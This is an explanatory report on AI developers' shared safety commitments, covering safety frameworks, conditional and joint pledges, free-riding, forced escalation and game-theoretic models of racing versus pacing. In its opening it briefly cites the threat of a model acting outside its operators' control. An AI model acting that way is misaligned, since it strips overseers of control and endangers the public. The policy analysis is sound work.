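# Free-riding and forced escalation in AI developers' shared safety commitments

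## Shared safety promises among AI developers, and two ways they fail

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. They also expose one another, and everyone else, to the same dangers, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that acts outside its operators' control, does the same damage whichever company built it.

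Since 2023, AI developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, keep protections in place, and slow down if the risks exceed what those protections can handle. They made some of these promises individually and others jointly with many companies. Keeping the promises takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors.

### What a safety framework contains

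A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

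A developer usually starts from a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each path, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Staff then test the model and must try hard to draw out everything it can do, because a half-hearted test can miss dangerous abilities. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards or hold the model back.

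Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that catch misuse, or limit who gets access. They can also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without the filters.

OpenAI, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not then release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the engineering without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, whatever its plans for release.

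The companies measure "meaningful help" against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The choice of baseline affects a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that baseline. A baseline fixed in the past doesn't change when a rival releases something dangerous. Meta's wording, on its natural reading, lets the baseline move. Once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the harm, so its marginal risk falls even though the model hasn't changed.

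METR also counted which provisions the twelve frameworks include. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover securing the model weights. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development, so the provisions that would most disadvantage a company in a race are among those more often left out. METR checked whether each provision was present, not how strict it was. All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, so a company can change a promise before it has to keep it.

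Governments have begun to back the frameworks with law, but they leave much of the content to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them define their own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

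### Promising alone, on condition, and together

A unilateral commitment binds a developer regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic made one in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers should stop racing (developing at full speed) and start pacing, which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's internal models and work. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for other developers, and in November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

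A conditional commitment binds a developer only while others keep the same commitment. A similar kind depends on the developer's own position in the race. Under its rewritten framework of February 2026, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Sceptics see conditions as a way of never having to act. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered Amodei's first essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they would not, he wrote, they were seeking regulatory capture, by which he means rules that only giants can afford to follow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) sets this dare beside Amodei's argument for a limit, which is that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over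 Chinese projects, developers who have not slowed at all will pull ahead. That is a serious reason for some condition, but it doesn't establish how large the lead is or who decides when it has gone.

A joint commitment is one that several developers make in the same text. Calling it joint doesn't specify whether it binds each signer unconditionally or only while the others comply. If the drafter leaves this open, each company can later pick the reading that suits it.

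The signers also differ from one agreement to the next. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta, which had signed the accord, did not sign the Paris call, and neither did the American or Chinese governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that nobody had yet made clear how the signatories would enforce the call.

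Some of the companies also want a standing institution. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared it to the regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to sources cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

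### Free-riding and forced escalation

Free-riding means benefiting from other developers' restraint without showing the same restraint. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both promise six weeks of safety testing before each release. Alder tests for six weeks. Birch tests for one, releases five weeks earlier and signs up customers who would otherwise have waited. Birch also benefits from Alder's testing, which means fewer dangerous models are released, the public stays calm and legislators don't intervene.

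Birch could free-ride without breaking a promise. It could have declined to sign, or signed a commitment so vague that one week of testing would fulfill it. Outsiders may not notice either way, because a developer can make the same reassuring announcement after a hurried test as after a thorough one.

An episode from early 2026 comes close to a real case of free-riding. Anthropic refused to let its models serve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios concluded that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. The episode shows the incentive to free-ride, since Anthropic lost business because of its restraint and a rival won some. It is weaker evidence of free-riding itself, because Axios mentions no shared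 promise that OpenAI could have broken, and OpenAI says it has many of the same safety concerns.

Forced escalation occurs when a rival's or partner's move leads a developer to make a riskier release or weaken its safeguards when it otherwise would not have. In another invented example, a company called Cedar has a strong model and plans to spend until June finishing the filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. In April, a company called Dogwood releases an equally strong model with a weak filter. Cedar's largest customers begin to leave, so Cedar releases its model in May with the filter half tested. Only Cedar's release is forced escalation, because Cedar had already decided against taking that risk.

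"Forced escalation" is not a settled term. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, of "race conditions". "Forced escalation" is narrower than these descriptions of a whole industry, because it applies to a single decision by a single company. Whether it applies to Cedar's decision depends on what Cedar would have done if Dogwood had waited. Outsiders can seldom judge this with much confidence, and Cedar's managers have an obvious motive for claiming that they had no choice.

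Calling escalation "forced" is also generous to the companies, since they decide whether to escalate. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that the race is the developers' own fault because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law and did not. Companies sometimes resist the pressure. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next system. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gaps that small make a rival's release hard to ignore, but companies can still choose not to respond.

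Careful companies can apply the pressure too. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. This works best when Anthropic is ahead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practice, which is a bad trade-off if the best practice on offer is still inadequate. Ending the rivalry altogether would also have drawbacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

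The two failures can reinforce each other. Birch's early release could tempt Alder to cut its own testing next time, so one company's free-riding can pressure another to escalate. Either failure can also happen alone, since Dogwood, for instance, may never have promised anything.

### The comparison with military alliances

Glenn Snyder described a similar pair of failures among allied states in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He distinguished abandonment, in which an ally withholds the support it owes, from entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. He argued that reducing one risk increases the other. A firm commitment makes abandonment less likely, but it also makes entrapment more likely, because an ally who feels sure of support may grow reckless.

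In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked why alliances among several great powers fail in two opposite ways. In chain-ganging, which they saw in 1914, states follow a reckless ally into war because its defeat would endanger them. In buck-passing, which they saw in the 1930s, states leave others to stop an aggressor. They traced the difference largely to beliefs about warfare. Leaders who think attackers have the advantage rush in because they fear an ally will collapse quickly, while leaders who trust in defence think they can safely wait.

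Free-riding looks much like buck-passing, and a developer that keeps its word while others drop theirs is in the position of the abandoned ally. Forced escalation looks like entrapment. Part of Glenn Snyder's trade-off between abandonment and entrapment also applies. A developer that commits unilaterally gives its rivals no formal way to loosen its safeguards, but it stays exposed to free-riders. A conditional commitment offers some protection against free-riders, but it lets a rival's lapse weaken the developer's own safeguards.

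Allies owe each other defence and developers do not, so the comparison with alliances fails on this point. A state gets entrapped because it owes its ally defence, or because it would be in danger if the ally fell. Cedar escalates because Dogwood is succeeding, and the pressure comes from customers and investors, not from any duty to Dogwood. The usual remedy for entrapment, loosening the commitment to the ally, also fails, because the commitment Cedar would have to loosen is its safety promise, and loosening that is the escalation. An arms race between rivals is a closer parallel here.

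### Timeline

Most of the shared promises so far have been voluntary. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". In the most recent step, an administrative one, White House officials met the accord's signers on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The two sides set deadlines of the end of December for an internal monitoring team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards.

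| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make safety commitments at the White House | Joint |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks; METR counts four more since | Joint |
| 2024 to 2025 | Developers, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, adopt competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones | Conditional |
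| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its framework and adds the "significant lead" condition | Conditional |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI developers issue a joint letter | Appeal |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis endorse slower development within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count | Statement of intent |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Joint |
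| November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments back the Paris call | Joint |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei outlines federal legislation; OpenAI proposes shared safety standards | Proposals |
| 3 December 2026 | White House officials and the accord's signers set the first deadlines | Follow-up to the accord |

### The decisions a drafter faces

The drafter of such a commitment must first ask whether restraint can benefit a company whose rivals may not restrain themselves. If it can, the drafter must decide who has to join and what would keep them in, and then which promises the company should make alone and which only with others. If the company wants to be released from a promise when a rival's safeguards are weaker, the commitment needs a clause that allows this, and the wording determines how easily the company can use it.

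Promises that depend on rivals' conduct also require a way to check what those rivals are building. Checking is difficult because of deployment lag, the time between when a company has a model internally and when rivals can observe it. A rival will eventually move ahead, and a company that has made such a promise must know beforehand how it will keep it when that happens. Competitors that agree to hold back may need permission under competition law, and perhaps a new law to make the agreement binding. Someone must later judge whether the companies kept their commitment. All of these decisions involve the general question of when collective restraint holds.

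## Working out whether restraint can pay

A developer that slows down is certain to give something up, but what it gains depends on what its rivals do. Anyone drafting a shared commitment therefore has to analyze the companies' choices together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, provides a way to do this. Two small examples show why some promises need a penalty behind them while others need only trust.

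### Two games for four developers

Suppose four developers each decide whether to slow down. A developer that slows loses 3 in sales and position. It also makes everyone a little safer, which is worth 1 to each of the four, including the one that slowed. If all four slow, each gains 4 in safety, loses 3 and comes out 1 ahead. If one carries on while the other three slow, it gains 3 and loses nothing.

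A developer that slows gains 1 from doing so and gives up 3, so it loses 2 whatever the others do. All four can see this, so none of them slows, and each ends with 0 instead of the 1 it would have had if all had slowed. This pure case of free-riding is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting but all are worse off when everyone defects.

Now suppose that partial restraint achieves nothing. Slowing still lowers a developer's payoff by 3, but the four developers avert a disaster only if all of them slow. Averting it is worth 4 to each. A developer that is sure the other three will slow gets 1 by slowing and 0 by carrying on, so slowing is its best choice. If even one developer carries on, each one that slowed loses 3 and gains nothing. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

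| Other developers that slow | Prisoner's dilemma: slow | Prisoner's dilemma: carry on | Stag hunt: slow | Stag hunt: carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, which are outcomes that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one, all four developers slow, and in the other, none does. Which one they reach depends on how confident each developer is that the others will slow. If a developer thinks that each of the others will slow with probability p, independently, the chance that all three slow is p³, and slowing is the better choice only if 4p³ exceeds 3. The developer must therefore be about 91% sure of each rival. If it is only 85% sure, it does better to carry on. If the three rivals will all slow or all refuse together, for example because they are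 waiting for the same law, being 75% sure that they will slow is enough.

The remedies differ too. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the others have slowed doesn't help, and the drafter must add a penalty or reward worth more than 2. In the stag hunt, the companies need only good enough proof. A drafter who mistakes a dilemma for a stag hunt will write a pact that relies on reassurance, and the mistake shows when a company can see its rivals slowing and speeds up anyway. A drafter who makes the opposite mistake will give up on a pact that reassurance could have held together, and the sign of this is that no company slows, though each would if the others did.

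Some executives describe their position as a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers universal restraint to none and can say so without giving anything up. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the company would still pause once the others had.

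*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual label and lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates, such as the probability of doom. This is sensible because the kind of game developers face depends on those values.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Real developers choose repeatedly, watching each other and adjusting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this and ask when profit alone would make them hold back.

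At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its rival sees any change at once. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability.

The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, also rises, at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives if it has not arrived already. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap between that firm and the threshold widens. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed until the threshold catches up. Disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

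Until then, a firm earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment, where A is its own capability and B its rival's. The number α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

The two firms start level, on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and run no risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so each firm's stream of profits is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit.

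If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they move away from the threshold and the hazard can rise as they go. Fudenberg and Koh reduce this changing hazard to a single number, the effective hazard h, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

Comparing the two values shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. This is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together.

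The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that races no matter what. If the leader drops from full speed to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. Because the rival keeps advancing, the leader gets none of the relief it would get if both slowed, and β does not enter the calculation. The hazard must therefore be higher for slowing alone to be worthwhile than for slowing together.

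| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Position of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing from a tie on the threshold | Both earn more by racing together |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | Both racing and pacing | Each does best to race if the other always will, though both would earn at least as much by pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | A leader gains from a spell of pacing even if its rival always races |

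When the hazard is low, no promise can restrain the firms. A firm that races from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and its rival can't get ahead. Racing therefore guarantees it at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, which is more than pacing offers. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, permanent joint racing is the only equilibrium outcome from a tie on the threshold, even when they can reward or punish past conduct.

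The middle range resembles the stag hunt. It also contains the example that Fudenberg and Koh work through.

### A slowdown that pays only if the rival joins in

In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and its slope puts the effective hazard at 0.9, between the two cutoffs. Starting from a tie on the threshold, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448.

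In one example, the leading firm is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the follower keeps racing, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat over that interval, because its own progress raises profit at rate 1 and the follower's lowers it at rate 1. The leader earns 0.1504 in that time. Both firms then race, which adds 0.1892 for the leader after discounting for the wait. The total is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader rejects the slowdown.

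Suppose instead that the follower stops racing when it draws level, and that both firms pace from then on. The leader's initial payoff is still 0.1504, but the future now adds 0.2195, for a total of about 0.370. Slowing down now gains the leader about 7%, compared with a loss of about 1.5% before. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria, because the leader should race if it expects its rival to race forever, but let the rival catch up if it expects the rival to pace once it draws level.

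These figures also show that restraint can be worthwhile at a lower chance of cooperation if a developer can change course. A leader that could resume racing as soon as it saw the follower refuse to pace would need only about a 17% chance. The developers in the stag hunt needed 91% because each had to commit fully before learning what the others had done. The 17% comes from invented parameters and assumes instant observation, so it is not an estimate for real companies, but it suggests trying restraint in small steps that a company can reverse.

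Fudenberg and Koh's two equilibria leave open which one the firms would reach. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives a pessimistic answer using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population of developers. Suppose powerful AI is close and ignoring safety lets a developer move s times as fast. When the probability of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe development wins out even though the population would be better off developing safely. If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, that range is 33% to 78%.

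### How the threat of racing sustains pacing

When two firms pace together, each is tempted to dash ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show how the prospect of a race can remove that temptation. Under a grim trigger, both firms pace for as long as both have always paced, and both race forever after any departure. In the worked example, a firm that breaks away from a tie gets 0.3448 instead of 0.4, because its rival responds immediately and the dash never builds a lead.

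The threat is credible in this range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for a wide class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing can then hold if and only if each firm values it at least as much as mutual racing at every level of capability along the way. Above the upper cutoff, the threat of endless racing is not credible, but the firms can sustain pacing without it.

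Forced escalation therefore has a second role, because fear of it keeps both firms at the safe speed. In the model, neither firm misreads its rival's speed, but a real company could mistake a product launch for a breach and start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. The firms also might not carry out the threat, since both may still earn more by returning to pacing after a breach. A firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the agreement. Hidden development weakens the threat too, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out.

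An agreement that would have been worthwhile early can stop being worthwhile once capability is far above the safety threshold. From that starting point, a leader following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to risk.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the same α and β as before, both racing and pacing are equilibria if safety advances at 0.5. If it advances at 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In this model, safety research makes the world safer and also reduces what a developer gains by moving faster than safety does. But when the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast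 as the firms can.

### When stopping is permanent

A firm can threaten to race in the future only if it can end its pause. *Racing to Ruin*, which appeared two months earlier, models the opposite case, in which both firms advance at full speed until they stop and can't restart afterward. The danger comes from advancing, not from using existing technology, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and their profits continue.

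Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can still emerge if each firm sees the other's decision immediately. The race has a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop if it believed that its rival would advance no further. A firm at the ceiling stops immediately if its rival has already left the race. If two firms reach the ceiling together, either can end the race by stopping, since the other will see this and stop too. Neither has a reason to go on, and the frontier never passes the ceiling. There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all.

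Competition can raise the ceiling substantially. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. If their relative progress doesn't affect the shares, they stop after about 1.0 units of development. If it has a moderate effect, the ceiling rises to about 3.5, and both firms reach it if one has the role of stopping first. They then run far more risk than they would if progress didn't affect their shares, even though each can see everything its rival does.

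This kind of restraint also requires trust that the rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh consider a setting so dangerous that two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, then add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. If trust is high, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

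A firm can need very little trust in its rival. With the paper's illustrative values and moderately quick detection, its formulas put the two boundaries at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. In that example, safe profits forever are worth 10 and endless racing about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival will stop makes the risk worthwhile. When a joint stop is worth little more than racing, as in the stag hunt above, the firms need much more trust.

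Most corporate promises are closer to the reversible pause. Anthropic, for example, could end its six-week delay of pretraining whenever it chose. A developer that can end its pause can still threaten to retaliate against a rival, but the rival can never count on the pause lasting.

### More rivals and a bigger prize

The earlier paper *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger changes with the number of competitors. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Disaster follows with probability one minus the winner's safety level. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a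 disaster.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) as long as μ is below en. With μ and e both equal to 1, this probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. It rises with the number of teams because each team gives up less by taking risks. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose lapse causes the disaster.

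When every team knows every capability, the corresponding figures are 67% and 83%. The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks and seldom win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the danger still rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five. With μ at 6, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, it falls from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Having fewer developers is therefore generally safer in close races, but not in every race.

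Enmity may be easier to change than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model under which the winner donates a fixed share of any enormous profits. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with μ and e at 1. Both pledge half the prize to causes that they value somewhat less than keeping the money, regarding a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the model's formulas, the danger falls from 67% to about 49% because the teams have less to gain from beating each other. This restraint raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half the prize, because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize.

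*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

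That reasoning could explain why executives warn about a technology while building it, though it doesn't show that real companies have passed the critical number. The reasoning also complicates proposals to limit developers' resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put them into both speed and safety.

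### How much of the race is a fight for position

A developer may race because others would bear most of the harm from its speed, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure these two reasons separately. In its model, each laboratory chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of every laboratory, and a laboratory that reaches highly capable AI earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

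Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule for all three laboratories in his main example, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which equals the loss from waiting. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so its threshold rises to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing laboratory refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

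| Three laboratories | Computing power for research | Time to highly capable AI | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's payoff formula, the laboratories' combined future value is more than three times as high under the common rule as under racing. But a promise alone to follow the rule wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. The apparent contradiction with Fudenberg and Koh comes mainly from timing. Gan's laboratories choose one research share for the whole period, so none can punish another for breaking its word, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at every moment. Whether a commitment needs an outside enforcer therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers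 can detect and respond to a breach.

The table makes the estimate of what drives racing look more secure than it is. Removing the prize contest first closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if the laboratories first count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest closes only another 39%. The average is about 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, which builds much of the result into the model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative.

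His results on safety spending depend less on the exact split. If a rule makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the racing laboratories raise their research share to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed. A promise that covers safeguards but doesn't limit speed can lose part of its benefit this way.

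In Gan's model, as in the others, additional rivals are dangerous. He calculates a 53% risk for two racing laboratories and 81% for four or five. If each new laboratory also brings its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five laboratories. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one developer credibly commits to slowing down by itself, its rivals will slow down too, whereas Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize and that they may even speed up.

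### Two firms, a known risk and a private loss

All of these results rest on simplifications, some of which matter a great deal to anyone drafting a commitment. Fudenberg and Koh prove the three-region result for two firms with identical prospects. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms because every firm can see when another stops, but the grim trigger becomes fragile in a larger group because any member can set it off. When firms differ, pacing must still be worth at least as much as racing to each of them, so whether the agreement holds depends on the developer with the most to gain from a race. A leader must also let the follower catch up, which Amodei doesn't want American companies to do for Chinese ones.

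The model also assumes that the firms agree on the danger, but real developers disagree about it. Suppose that one firm in the worked example puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The more optimistic firm values racing at 1/2.4, or about 0.417, and pacing at only 0.4. It will race, and the threat of a race won't deter it because it prefers one. Better evidence about risk can therefore do more for an agreement than better enforcement. The safety threshold is idealised too, since everyone in the model can see it and no developer can raise it by redefining what counts as safe. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) test how people actually play, which isn't always as the equations assume.

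The model's most consequential assumption is that a disaster costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms which also cared about the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain, so the model understates developers' capacity for restraint. It also shows that a race can suit the firms and still be dangerous for the public. In the worked example, a constant hazard of 0.4 brings disaster after 2.5 units of time on average. The firms race anyway because, at a discount rate of 3, they value profits that far away at less than a thousandth of today's.

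Cooperation between the firms doesn't guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development, and it gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. A commitment that is profitable for its signers may still expose outsiders to dangers they never accepted.

The models fit best when a disaster at one company ruins every company, but many harms would not. An AI system that helps criminals attack hospitals may do little harm to its developer and none to its rivals, in which case the companies would take into account far less than the real hazard. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster could also hit every firm by leading to a complete ban on the technology. If developers believed such a ban was a real prospect, they would take a greater hazard into account, and restraint would be more likely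 to benefit them.

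## Deciding who must join and what keeps them in

Even when every developer would gain from joint restraint, each could gain more by leaving the restraint to the others. A developer can do this by never signing the agreement, or by signing and then doing less than it promised. A penalty for broken promises discourages signatories from cheating, but it also gives developers a reason not to sign.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that analysts often confuse the problem of getting states to join a treaty with the problem of keeping them in it. International law expects states to keep the treaties they sign, but no norm obliges them to sign any. Similarly, Barrett notes that courts can enforce a lawful contract between firms, but the contract doesn't bind a firm that never joined it.

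He also gives a reason to deal with outsiders before dealing with cheating by members. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so an agreement that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating. This assumes that everyone can see what each member does. A developer may cheat unnoticed, whereas leaving is public, so a drafter still has to deal with both.

### How many developers the risk requires

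How many developers must join an agreement depends on how their efforts combine. Economists call it summation when protection is the total of everyone's efforts. In a weakest-link case, protection is only as good as the smallest effort, just as a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

Help with biological weapons is close to the weakest-link case. Someone seeking it needs only one capable model that will provide it, so one careless developer can undo the work of five careful ones. Automated fraud is closer to summation. Suppose five developers' models each account for 20 of every 100 fraud attempts, and four of the developers adopt a filter that stops 90% of the attempts made with their models. Attempts using the four members' models fall from 80 to 8, those using the outsider's model stay at 20, and the total falls to 28.

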